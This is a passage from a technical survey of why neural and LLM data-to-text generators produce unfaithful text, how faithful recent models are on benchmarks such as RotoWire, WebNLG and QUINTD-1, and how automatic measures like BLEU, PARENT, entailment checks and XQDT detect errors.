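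An older comparison on RotoWire comes closer to testing the cause. Wiseman and colleagues built two generators that could copy values from the table. One chose each word from the table values and the whole vocabulary together. The other decided whether to copy before choosing a word, and when it copied, it chose only among the table values. It was also trained with labels showing which words in the references were copies. On the development games, 47% of the facts extracted from the first generator's text matched the table, against 71% for the second. Yet the two predicted the human summaries almost equally well, with perplexities of 7.46 and 7.44 (lower is better), so the training objective barely distinguished between them despite the difference in accuracy.

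Perplexity also doesn't reveal a problem called exposure bias. During training, the network predicts each word from the human-written words before it, but in use it has to continue its own text, where one wrong word can make others more likely. In the report on the Jazz and the Rockets, the generator wrongly wrote that the Rockets had secured "the victory", then added "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues attribute the mention of the home crowd to the language model, and the phrase follows naturally from the claim of victory.

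*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) similarly proposes that current models hallucinate when they give little attention to the supplied context and the text they have already generated activates patterns from training. The paper offers this explanation mainly to justify its own training method. A direct test of exposure bias would give the same generator a correct and an incorrect beginning for the same source, then compare how many errors follow each.

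### Selecting and comparing in long tables

A RotoWire source has 628 records on average, and a summary mentions only some of them. The same value can belong to several players, so copying the right kind of number isn't enough. In one game that Wiseman and colleagues reproduce, four of the nine players listed made eight field goals. Other statements require a calculation because no cell contains the result. To write that one team out-rebounded another, a generator has to find both totals and compare them.

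The way a network receives a table makes this harder. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) explains that language models receive structured data as one flat sequence of tokens that doesn't explicitly mark each token's structural role. The model must therefore link each number to its player through attention alone.

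Song and colleagues' results for a prompted Qwen3-32B suggest that length is not the main difficulty, because errors don't rise steadily with the size of the source. The last column of the table is the number of errors divided by the average length of the text.

| Domain | Source length (tokens) | Text length (tokens) | Errors per text | Errors per 100 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 122 | 35 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
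| Ice hockey | 335 | 75 | 0.63 | 0.8 |
| Phones | 1,280 | 183 | 0.49 | 0.3 |
| Weather | 3,294 | 127 | 2.53 | 2.0 |
| Health charts | 3,742 | 72 | 0.99 | 1.4 |

Phone records are about ten times as long as general-facts records, but the model made far fewer errors on phones relative to the length of its texts. A phone description mostly repeats labelled specifications. A weather forecast has to condense many readings into a summary of a few days, and weather had by far the most errors.

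In a forecast for the town of Goulding, a small model trained by Song and colleagues gave 7.77°C with moderate rain on 3 January and 7.46°C with overcast clouds "the following day". The source lists both readings under 3 January, at 12:00 and 18:00. The model copied the numbers correctly but apparently treated the next reading as the next day.

Shorter training examples reduced such errors. Song and colleagues had a large model write texts about weather records, then trained a small model on the results. The small model made 4.08 errors per forecast when trained on 500 full records, and 2.68 when trained on about 1,100 shortened ones. The larger number of examples may explain some of the drop, but the large model probably also wrote more accurate texts when it had less to summarise.

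### Unfamiliar facts and formats

If a predicate was absent from its training data, a network has no learned wording for it and may substitute familiar wording that means something different. This is one likely reason NILC did much worse on new categories than on familiar ones in the 2020 WebNLG competition.

Song and colleagues found a more extreme failure when a small model trained on short sources was given long ones. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on WebNLG, after converting the triples into the file formats used in QUINTD-1. On general facts, which resemble WebNLG, its errors halved from 0.74 to 0.37 per text. On weather, they rose from 6.10 to 16.66, and the average forecast grew from 126 tokens to 767. WebNLG references usually express every triple, so the model probably learned to report everything in its input, which works badly when the input is three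 thousand tokens of weather readings.

Unfamiliar material can't explain every such failure. The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model made 1.71 errors per text on general facts before the same kind of fine-tuning and 5.49 after it, even though these facts were the most familiar sources in the test.

### Prompted LLMs

A prompted LLM has learned from vast amounts of ordinary prose, in which biographies mention nationalities and product descriptions praise the product, so it may add such details when the source lacks them. Errors in WikiBio's pairings can't directly teach it to add a nationality, because it hasn't been fine-tuned on the task's references. *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data* (Anders, 2021) gives the example of a source with only Sir Francis Drake's name, birth year and occupation, from which a model with general knowledge could easily produce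 "an English naval officer".

Song and colleagues' results suggest that additions and incorrect facts have partly different causes in these models. With prompting alone, Qwen3-32B made an average of 0.35 uncheckable statements and 0.50 incorrect ones per text across the five domains. Fine-tuning on WebNLG's human-written references, which stay close to their sources, reduced uncheckable statements by more than three quarters, to 0.08, but incorrect ones by less than a fifth, to 0.41. On general facts, the share of texts with an uncheckable statement fell from 29% to 3%, while the texts became only about 18% shorter, so brevity explains little of the change.

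Many additions most likely reflect a tendency to write a certain kind of text, which clean examples can change. Avoiding incorrect facts depends more on selecting and combining values correctly, and short WebNLG sources give little practice at that. GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, reported the data more accurately than Qwen3-32B but was no better at leaving out extra material. It made 0.47 uncheckable statements per text and 0.14 incorrect ones, whereas Qwen3-32B made more incorrect statements than uncheckable ones.

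Common associations can also override information in a prompt. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models to choose which of two similar scientists matched a description. The last fact in each description ruled one of them out. For example, a model might be asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein was the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. It may choose Einstein despite the "not" because he is so strongly associated with special relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

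Hu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which the more frequent association in the training data determines the output. They assume that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their questions also depend on remembered facts about the scientists, whereas a data-to-text source supplies the facts, so their error rates don't apply to data-to-text generation. Giving a language model a source that contradicts its stored knowledge is a separate test of the same tendency.

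Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. LLMs contain many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some specialise in copying. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) identified a small set of heads that copy whole words as concepts rather than as strings of tokens. Disabling these heads caused large drops in accuracy on a copying task. This is causal evidence that LLMs rely on particular components to use the context correctly, though the experiment didn't involve tables.

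The signs of failure are more spread out. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) compared attention patterns in correct and incorrect outputs. The differences were greatest in the middle layers and involved many attention heads, and no head that its detector relied on was shared by all three model families. The differences are only correlated with errors, so they may result from an error already under way rather than cause it.

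## How faithful are large language models at this task now?

In early 2024, freely downloadable language models wrote fluent descriptions of data, but most descriptions contained mistakes. For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek gave the QUINTD-1 records to three open models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. The models had no training for the task and no examples in the prompt. They had to write weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and short descriptions of things listed in Wikidata.

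Song and colleagues report that 76 to 86% of the resulting texts contained at least one factual or semantic error. Human annotators and GPT-4 checked the texts separately, and both found errors in more than 80% of them overall.

### Why the records had to be new

Kasner and Dušek downloaded new records to avoid test leakage, in which a model has seen the test material during training. A model can't have memorised a report of a hockey game played after its release. But a model that has seen a WebNLG test source next to its reference may be able to write a faithful text from memory, so its score is little evidence of how it would handle a new record.

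The protection is weaker for some records, such as the one for the Lava Yuva Pro, a phone released in October 2022 whose specifications could already be in a model's training data. It also weakens over time, because Kasner and Dušek published the records and the models' outputs in 2024, and developers of later models may have trained on them. This probably does little harm, since there are no human references to memorise and most of the published outputs contain errors. Kasner and Dušek's download tool is a more lasting safeguard because anyone can use it to collect new records. *FreshTab* (2025) also uses fresh data, for texts about tables.

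### The same test with later models

In 2026, Song and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on 100 of the original records in each domain. GPT-5.1 compared each text with its source and marked the errors. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge, and its reliability is a separate question. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

| System | General facts | Ice hockey | Phones | Weather | Health charts |
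|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 2.53 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 6.10 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.36 |

These are errors per text, whereas the 2024 figures are percentages of texts with an error. We can still compare them roughly, because every faulty text has at least one error. If the average is 0.12 errors, at most 12% of the texts are faulty (for GPT-4.1 on general facts, the actual figure is 11%). If we apply this limit in each domain, and assume that every text is faulty where the average is above one, at most 56% of GPT-4.1's texts across the five domains are faulty. The limit for Qwen3-32B is 71% with prompting alone and 44% after fine-tuning. All three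 limits are below the 76 to 86% of 2024. The judge has changed since then, but models have very probably improved.

The counts are not comparable with the word-by-word error counts for the WebNLG systems, because GPT-5.1 had much more lenient instructions, which told it to ignore omissions and accept rounded values and shortened names. The counts also depend on the judge. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the second judge, found more errors than GPT-5.1 in the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B's texts in every domain. On general facts, for example, it found 0.38 errors per text, while GPT-5.1 found 0.09.

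Fine-tuning on WebNLG helped Qwen3-32B in four domains, though WebNLG contains no hockey games, weather readings or health charts. The hockey reports improved most, from 63 errors in 100 texts to 2. They also became about half as long, but that can't account for a thirtyfold drop. Phone descriptions got slightly worse. Song and colleagues suspect that the model already contained a lot of information about phones and that fine-tuning made it less able to use it.

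Phones were also GPT-4.1's weakest domain, although it did better than the prompted Qwen3-32B in the other four. Most of its errors across the five domains were uncheckable statements, so it may have added information about the phones from its training data, or praise typical of product descriptions. The overall counts aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

It isn't clear whether GPT-4.1 or the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B is more faithful overall. Averaged across domains, GPT-4.1 makes 0.57 errors per text and Qwen3-32B makes 0.61. But when Song and colleagues break the errors down by type, GPT-4.1's total is 0.68. The two figures match for the Qwen3 models, so one of the GPT-4.1 figures is probably a mistake.

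### Why weather is still difficult

Every Qwen3 model tested made the most errors on weather. Song and colleagues conclude that weather is the hardest domain for all models, but GPT-4.1 made fewer errors on weather than on phones. In a human check of twelve records per domain, the large Qwen3 model also did better on weather than on phones or health charts. Those records were chosen to cover different kinds of error, so they are not a representative sample.

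The main difficulty is condensing many readings into a short forecast. In the Goulding record, where a small model put a reading on the wrong day, the temperatures for 7 January are 11.91, 10.37, 16.6 and 14.31°C at six-hour intervals, all with overcast skies. A good forecast might predict cloudy weather with temperatures between 10 and 17°C. To write this, a model has to select all the readings for that day, ignore the neighbouring days and find the lowest and highest temperatures.

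The small model's forecast instead gives 17.19°C and heavy rain for 7 January, which matches none of the four readings.

The forecasts also leave out a lot. GPT-5.1 rated how much of the important content each text covered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means several key omissions. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored 4.61 on general facts but only 2.76 on weather. So even this model makes its 1.86 errors per forecast in texts that omit much of what a reader would want to know.

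### Training a small model on a large model's texts

The distilled model in the table has only 1.7 billion parameters, but it made fewer errors than the prompted Qwen3-32B in every domain except phones. Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher was Qwen3-32B, either with prompting alone or after fine-tuning on WebNLG. It wrote a text for each record, and the student trained on these texts in place of human references. This means no one has to write texts about phones or weather, but the student also learns to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

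Song and colleagues had only 100 records per domain, so they made more by taking parts of each one. A hockey record has eight blocks of information, such as the home team or the away score. These can form 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty combinations, so 100 records become 25,500. They also altered some records, for example by exchanging blocks between two games or changing a value in a health table.

When the fine-tuned teacher wrote texts for only the original 100 health charts, the student made 3.94 errors per caption, more than the 2.11 it made without any training. Adding the partial and altered records reduced this to 0.36. In four of the five domains, adding them also worked better than training on 500 complete records.

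A model can avoid errors by writing less, so Song and colleagues also had both LLM judges rate how well each text covered its source, from 1 to 5. For general facts, the judges had to consider every fact in the source, but for the other domains they considered only the content important to the task, such as the teams and score of a hockey game. The students covered more than untrained models of the same size or small models fine-tuned on WebNLG, and nearly as much as the teachers.

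This is good evidence that the students didn't become more accurate just by leaving things out. Their texts may still be incomplete, since the weather teacher's own coverage was poor. In one hockey report, the student gives the teams, league, starting time and final score of 1–2, but omits the period scores, which are in the source.

The distilled model's figures make it look somewhat better than it is, because Song and colleagues tried several training recipes and chose the best for each domain largely by its errors on the test records. The recipe that worked best overall gave 4.47 errors per forecast and 0.87 per phone description, compared with 2.01 and 0.65 for the recipes chosen for those domains. On general facts, the distilled model's apparent advantage over GPT-4.1 is small, at 10 errors in 100 texts against 12. Its advantage over a model of the same size without this training is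 much larger and doesn't depend on the choice of recipe.

### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, have a title that seems to mean that errors multiply as models grow. They actually found that errors fall. The word "exponentially" describes the shape of the decline:

F(x) = C e^(βx) + D

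Here *x* is the model's size in billions of parameters and F(x) is its factual inconsistency. D is the floor that F(x) approaches as models get larger, and C is how far above that floor a very small model is. The rate β was between −1.8 and −0.6 where the curve fitted well. If β is −1, a model with one billion parameters is 37% of C above the floor, and one with four billion is less than 2% of C above it.

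Researchers more often describe the effects of size with a power law, Ax^α + B. When α is negative, this curve also falls towards a floor, but more gradually. If α is −0.5, quadrupling a model's size always halves its distance from the floor. The choice of curve therefore affects how long adding parameters seems worthwhile.

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain fine-tuned 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on five datasets of short sources, including WebNLG and E2E. They scored the texts with four automatic measures. To compare the curves, they tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting and whether it fitted better than a flat line. They then compared the two directly with a statistical test. The exponential curve usually did better for Pythia and OPT, while for BLOOM both curves often failed the flat-line test.

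They conclude that inconsistency falls quickly up to three or four billion parameters and then levels off. The decline is convincing, but the levelling off is less so, because each family has only five to eight models, with at most two above four billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable values can easily fit so few points.

Mahapatra and Garain reached opposite conclusions about model size in two 2024 papers. In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, they fine-tuned twelve models from five families and found that the larger ones were often less faithful. A few months later, in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models for Data-to-Text*, they used the same twelve models and five datasets and found that larger models were generally more faithful.

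The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family on each dataset, which gives 25 comparisons for each measure.

| Measure | Study | Larger model better | Equal | Larger model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | *Impact of Model Size* | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| SummaC-Conv | *An Extensive Evaluation* | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| NEOverlap | *An Extensive Evaluation* | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| AlignScore | *An Extensive Evaluation* | 22 | 0 | 3 |
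| QAFactEval | *An Extensive Evaluation* | 24 | 0 | 1 |

BARTScore is the exception. It is based on the probability that a BART network assigns to each word of the text, given the source, so a text can lose points for expressing the right facts in a less predictable way. The differences in score are also very small. On WebNLG, for example, the smaller Llama 2 model scores 0.106 and the larger one 0.105.

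The two studies also generated the texts differently. *Impact of Model Size* used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, and *An Extensive Evaluation* used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier words. Mahapatra and colleagues later tried both methods. With beam search, inconsistency did rise with model size on E2E and ViGGO, a dataset about video games. They suggest that choosing the most probable words may reproduce errors from the training texts, which fits the earlier calculation about unsupported nationalities. But the other three datasets didn't show this reversal, so beam search explains only part of the disagreement, and BARTScore probably explains much of the rest.

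The four measures in *An Extensive Evaluation* mostly compare the generated text with the human reference instead of the source, so a model that learned to repeat unsupported claims from the references could score well. To check the results, Mahapatra and Garain asked three graduate students to look for facts that were wrong or irrelevant given the source. The larger model had fewer faulty texts in seven of nine comparisons. For T5 on E2E, the share fell from 23% to 15% with the larger model. But Mahapatra and Garain report that the students judged 20 texts per model and dataset by majority vote, so every percentage should be a multiple of five, and most are not. Either the description of the sample or the results must contain a mistake.

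Song and colleagues compared the generated text directly with the source and tested models of up to 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on WebNLG, Qwen3 made an average of 4.66 errors per text at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.53 at 8 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. Errors fell with each increase in size in all five domains. With prompting alone, the averages were 2.31, 1.32 and 1.02, although the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one on general facts and hockey. Larger models in other families did not always make fewer errors. With prompting alone, Gemma 3 made 4.66 errors per forecast at one billion parameters and 4.98 at 27 billion.

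The evidence suggests that larger models in the same family are usually more faithful. With short sources, the gains probably level off early because few errors remain, while with longer sources they continue well beyond four billion parameters. Size is still a poor guide to faithfulness when models are trained differently, as the distilled model's results show.

### Frontier models and rule-based systems

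GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 both date from 2025, and the three studies of model size used older models. None of these studies includes a frontier model from late 2026 or a rule-based system, so we can't use them to judge which of the two is now more faithful. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) cites models as recent as Claude Opus 5, but it is about sources that conflict with what a model has learned.

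Weather would be a particularly useful domain for comparing language models directly with rule-based systems. Fine-tuned models already make so few errors in hockey reports that a rule-based system could do little better. In forecasts, many errors come from assigning readings to the wrong day or combining them incorrectly. A program can select each day's readings by date and calculate the highest and lowest temperatures exactly, so rules are more likely to keep an advantage there.

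## Which automatic measures detect unfaithful text, and how do they work?

Developers change a system many times and can't reread hundreds of texts after every change, so they use automatic measures, which are programs that score each text. Some measures compare the text with a human-written reference and others compare it with the source data, so two measures can rank the same pair of texts differently.

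Dhingra and colleagues illustrate this with sentences about Michael Dahlquist, the drummer whose infobox doesn't mention his band. Two of them begin identically, with his name and his dates of birth and death. The faithful one ends "was a drummer from Seattle, Washington", and the infobox lists Seattle as his birthplace. The unfaithful one ends "was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead", and nothing in the infobox supports the band or California. According to the human reference, he played in the Seattle band Silkworm.

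### Word overlap with a reference

BLEU measures how many n-grams, or sequences of *n* words, a text shares with its reference. Let p_n be the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If the text repeats an n-gram, the repeats count only as often as the reference contains it. The score is

BLEU = B × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short texts. It is 1 if the text is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the text.

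If punctuation marks count as words, the unfaithful Dahlquist sentence shares 20 of its 23 words with the reference, 17 of 22 two-word sequences, 16 of 21 three-word sequences and 15 of 20 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.79. For the faithful sentence, the corresponding counts are 18 of 21, 15 of 20, 14 of 19 and 13 of 18. It is one word shorter than the reference, so B is 0.95 and its score is 0.73. The unfaithful sentence scores higher because it happens to contain "in the" and "band", as the reference does. "Washington" lowers the faithful sentence's score, although it comes from the infobox.

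BLEU can also give similar scores to whole systems that differ greatly in accuracy. In the E2E Challenge, Dušek and colleagues measured a BLEU score of 0.566 for the template system TUDA and 0.544 for the neural system Sheff2, although TUDA was far more accurate. The scores are close because TUDA's wording differs from that of the references.

BLEU works better when people have written the references specifically to describe the source. On WebNLG, Dhingra and colleagues found that its correlation with human ratings of nine systems was 0.86 for grammar and 0.78 for meaning. Even then, BLEU counts a wrong number the same way as a harmless synonym, as one unmatched word.

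### Checking facts one by one

The slot error rate counts errors in facts instead of words. A slot is an attribute that the source gives a value for, such as a restaurant's price range. Dušek and colleagues used this formula when they cleaned the E2E data:

slot error rate = (added slots + missing slots + wrong values) ÷ slots in the source

One source record has seven slots for a coffee shop called Cotto, including a price under £20 and a riverside location. A human-written description leaves out the price and puts Cotto in the city centre. That is one missing slot and one wrong value, so the slot error rate is 2/7, or 29%.

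The script that counts these errors works best on predictable wording. Dušek and colleagues checked its ratings of 200 human-written texts by hand and found that it had misrated 39. On 400 texts by the neural generator TGen, which mostly uses common phrasings, they found two mistakes. Someone also has to write patterns for every new kind of source, which is practical for eight restaurant attributes but not for the hundreds of predicates in WebNLG.

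"Slot error rate" refers to several formulas. *Maximizing Stylistic Control and Semantic Accuracy in NLG* (2019) also counts repeated slots and notes that the rate can exceed 1, because a text can have more errors than the source has slots. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) counts missed, incorrect and repeated slots but not additions, so a text that reports every slot correctly but also invents an award for the restaurant has an error rate of zero.

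Basketball tables have too many values for hand-written patterns, so Wiseman and colleagues used a trained extraction network instead. It looks for a name and a number in the same sentence, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", and predicts how they are related, in this case as a team and its points total. Let X(t) be the set of facts extracted from the generated text, X(y) the set extracted from the reference, and *s* the set of facts in the source. The main measures are

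relation generation precision = |X(t) ∩ s| ÷ |X(t)|

content selection precision = |X(t) ∩ X(y)| ÷ |X(t)|

content selection recall = |X(t) ∩ X(y)| ÷ |X(y)|

where |·| is the number of facts in a set and ∩ means the facts that two sets share. A further measure, content ordering, compares the sequence of facts in the text with the sequence in the reference, using the number of insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps needed to turn one into the other.

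Only relation generation measures faithfulness, and the RotoWire template far outscored the best neural generator on it. Content selection measures agreement with one human writer's choices. The template's content selection precision is 18.5% because it reports many true statistics that the writers left out. Its recall is 64.7%, compared with 27.2% for the neural generator.

The extraction network is more than 90% accurate on held-out data, but it finds only about 60% of the relations that the records support, and it misses claims such as the made-up fixtures in the template's text.

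Extraction is harder when the sources vary more. Dhingra and colleagues trained a similar network for WikiBio, and its F1 score was only 35.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are. Scores from a measure built on this network still correlated fairly well with people's judgments of which systems were better, at about 0.75. The network's mistakes probably average out over many texts, but the measure would be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is wrong.

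### Giving credit for words in the source

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) for datasets with unreliable references. Like BLEU, it compares n-grams, but it checks them against the table as well as the reference. In its simplest version, each n-gram *g* has a weight w(g), the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. With Dahlquist's table, "Seattle , Washington" has a weight of 1, "from Seattle" 0.5 and "Grateful Dead" 0.

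The precision for n-grams of length *n* is

P_n = Σ c(g) × [m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)] ÷ Σ c(g)

where c(g) is how often *g* occurs in the generated text and m(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. An n-gram gets full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise gets its table weight.

Recall has two parts. The part that uses the reference is

R_n = Σ k(g) × w(g) ÷ Σ r(g) × w(g)

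where r(g) is how often *g* occurs in the reference and k(g) is how many of those occurrences the generated text matches. "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so a text loses nothing by leaving it out. The other part, R_table, looks at each value in the table and calculates what share of its words appear in the text in the same order, then averages these shares. After combining the precisions and the reference recalls for *n* from 1 to 4 with geometric means, as in BLEU, PARENT calculates

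R = R_reference^(1−λ) × R_table^λ

and takes the F1 of precision and recall. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the table matters. When the reference covers little of the table, the usual method sets λ high.

PARENT scores the faithful Dahlquist sentence 0.84 and the unfaithful one 0.76, reversing BLEU's ranking. Dhingra and colleagues tested PARENT more widely by having people choose the better of two texts for 1,100 WikiBio tables, judging naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together. Across four very different systems, PARENT's correlation with these choices was 0.91 and BLEU's was 0.55. Four systems are very few for a correlation, but PARENT also did better on 13 versions of a single network, with a correlation of 0.76 compared with BLEU's 0.41. On those versions, the overlap score ROUGE had a correlation of −0.59, so a developer who used it to choose settings would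 tend to pick the worse ones.

PARENT is much less reliable for individual texts. Its scores matched human judgments of which of two texts was better only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% expected by chance.

The formula can't detect some errors. Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, so a sentence that called him "a drummer from Skokie, Illinois" would be wrong about his origin but would have the same PARENT precision as the faithful sentence. All the place names are in the table, and the weights don't depend on which field a name belongs to. Unsupported additions that are common in the references can also get full credit. Dhingra and colleagues consider it unlikely that a system would produce the same unsupported words as the reference. That is reasonable for a rare name like Silkworm, but less so for a nationality, which a network can learn to add from its training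 texts.

Later variants change what counts as support. PARENT-T, described in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), uses only the table, not the reference. *ToTTo* uses only the highlighted cells for the table part of recall, so a text gets no extra credit for reporting other cells.

### Entailment and question answering

Measures that count words can't detect whether a sentence matches its source in meaning. Natural language inference comes closer to doing so. It is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used an existing inference model to check whether a text follows from its source triples and whether the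 triples follow from the text.

The method first turns each triple into a simple sentence with a template. To find omissions, it uses the generated text as the premise and tests each template sentence as a hypothesis. To find hallucinations, it joins the template sentences into one premise and tests the whole generated text as the hypothesis. In the paper's example, the source contains two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and the generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

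| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is in the riverside area | 0.97 | Correct |
| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | Hallucination |

An inference model can detect additions that no one anticipated. For example, one description of a restaurant called Giraffe calls it "beautiful". The pattern-matching script for E2E ignores the word because beauty isn't one of its slots, but the inference model flags the text as a hallucination. The model labels the text only as a whole, so it doesn't show which words are wrong or how many errors there are.

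Accuracy again depends on how varied the wording is. On 400 expert-checked TGen texts, the entailment method was right for 97.8% and the script for 99.5%. On 200 human-written E2E texts, the method was right for only 60% and the script for 82%. Some failures come from overly literal matching, as when a text is marked as a hallucination for calling a restaurant "adult only" when the source says it is not family-friendly. Others come from templates that don't suit every value, such as one that works for "was French" but also produces "was United States".

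Long sources are also a problem because the inference model, RoBERTa, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and a weather record of more than 3,000 tokens won't fit. When the system is supposed to select which facts to include, testing for every fact in the source would wrongly flag facts it was right to leave out. Dušek and Kasner therefore recommend checking only for hallucinations unless the selected facts are known.

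*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) also compares meanings, by generating questions from the text and answering them from the source, then doing the reverse. A question about the text with no answer in the source probably indicates a hallucination, while a question about the source with no answer in the text probably indicates an omission. For example, one garbled text about the asteroid 101 Helena mentions a "james patson" who died in California. The program generates a question about where James Patson died, finds no answer in the triples and gives a score of 0. A developer can read the question and see what went wrong, which isn't possible with a BLEU or PARENT score.

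The answers don't have to match word for word. Rebuffel and colleagues use BERTScore to compare them. It measures similarity in meaning with a neural network, so "France" as a birthplace can partly match "French".

On WebNLG, the correlation with human ratings of meaning was 0.74 for Data-QuestEval, 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio, it was 0.18 for Data-QuestEval and below 0.10 for the other two. Rebuffel and colleagues suggest that WikiBio's larger tables and noisy references explain the lower correlations. The noise may be particularly harmful to Data-QuestEval because they generate questions and answers from the reference texts, then train its question-answering model to give those answers from the tables. For Dahlquist, this could mean training it to answer "Silkworm" from an infobox that doesn't mention the band. The metric may then count additions like this as supported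 by the table when it should detect them.

### A label for every fact

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned language models to list the differences between a set of triples and a text. The model gives each triple in the source one of three labels:

- **Correct:** the text expresses the triple accurately.
- **Incorrect:** the text expresses it with one wrong element, or with the subject and object swapped.
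- **Omitted:** the text doesn't mention it, or at least two of its three elements don't match.

It also writes out any fact that appears only in the text as a new triple, labelled "extra", which is an addition. The scores for a generated text are

P = correct ÷ (correct + extra + incorrect)

R = correct ÷ (correct + omitted + incorrect)

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give an example with five triples about Marie Curie. The text correctly reports her birth year, her field and her discovery of radium. It says she was born in Krakow, while the source says Warsaw, and it omits the year of her death. It also mentions her move to Paris and her husband Pierre, neither of which is in the source. The counts are 3 correct, 1 incorrect, 1 omitted and 2 extra, so

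P = 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.50

R = 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55

The omitted year of death lowers only recall. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) warns that most current faithfulness measures are precision measures, so they need a separate check of coverage.

The same formulas work with labels assigned by hand. Suppose the Dahlquist source consists of five facts, which are his birth date, birthplace, death date, death place and occupation. The faithful sentence includes four of them. The unfaithful sentence includes three and adds two claims that are not in the source (that he belonged to the Grateful Dead and that the band is from California). The table includes both the resulting scores and those that Dhingra and colleagues published.

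| Measure | Faithful sentence | Unfaithful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PARENT | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Slot error rate, with a script that knows only the five facts (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Slot error rate, counting every addition (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Precision with XQDT's formula | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Recall with XQDT's formula | 0.80 | 0.60 |

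BLEU and ROUGE rank the unfaithful sentence higher, and the other measures rank it lower. The limited script ranks the sentences correctly only because the unfaithful one leaves out the birthplace. The script has no pattern for bands, so the invented band doesn't affect the score. An entailment model should reject the unfaithful sentence, but a strict one might also reject the faithful sentence, because being born in Seattle doesn't quite entail being "from" there.

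### How well XQDT finds errors

To train XQDT, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues took matching triples and texts from WebNLG and E2E and introduced labelled errors by editing the triples. Adding a triple creates an omission in the text, removing one creates an addition, and changing one element of a triple creates an incorrect fact. They tested the models on examples made in the same way. The table shows F1 scores (in %) for detecting each error type, for the XQDT version built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and for GPT-5.1 with a prompt that explains the error types.

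| Test data | Model | Extra | Omitted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | GPT-5.1, prompted | 18.0 | 81.7 | 78.1 |
| WebNLG | XQDT, Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| E2E | GPT-5.1, prompted | 35.7 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| E2E | XQDT, Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 99.0 | 97.7 |

Extra content is the hardest error to identify in nearly every case. A model has to compose a triple for it, whereas for the other errors it can copy the faulty triple from the source.

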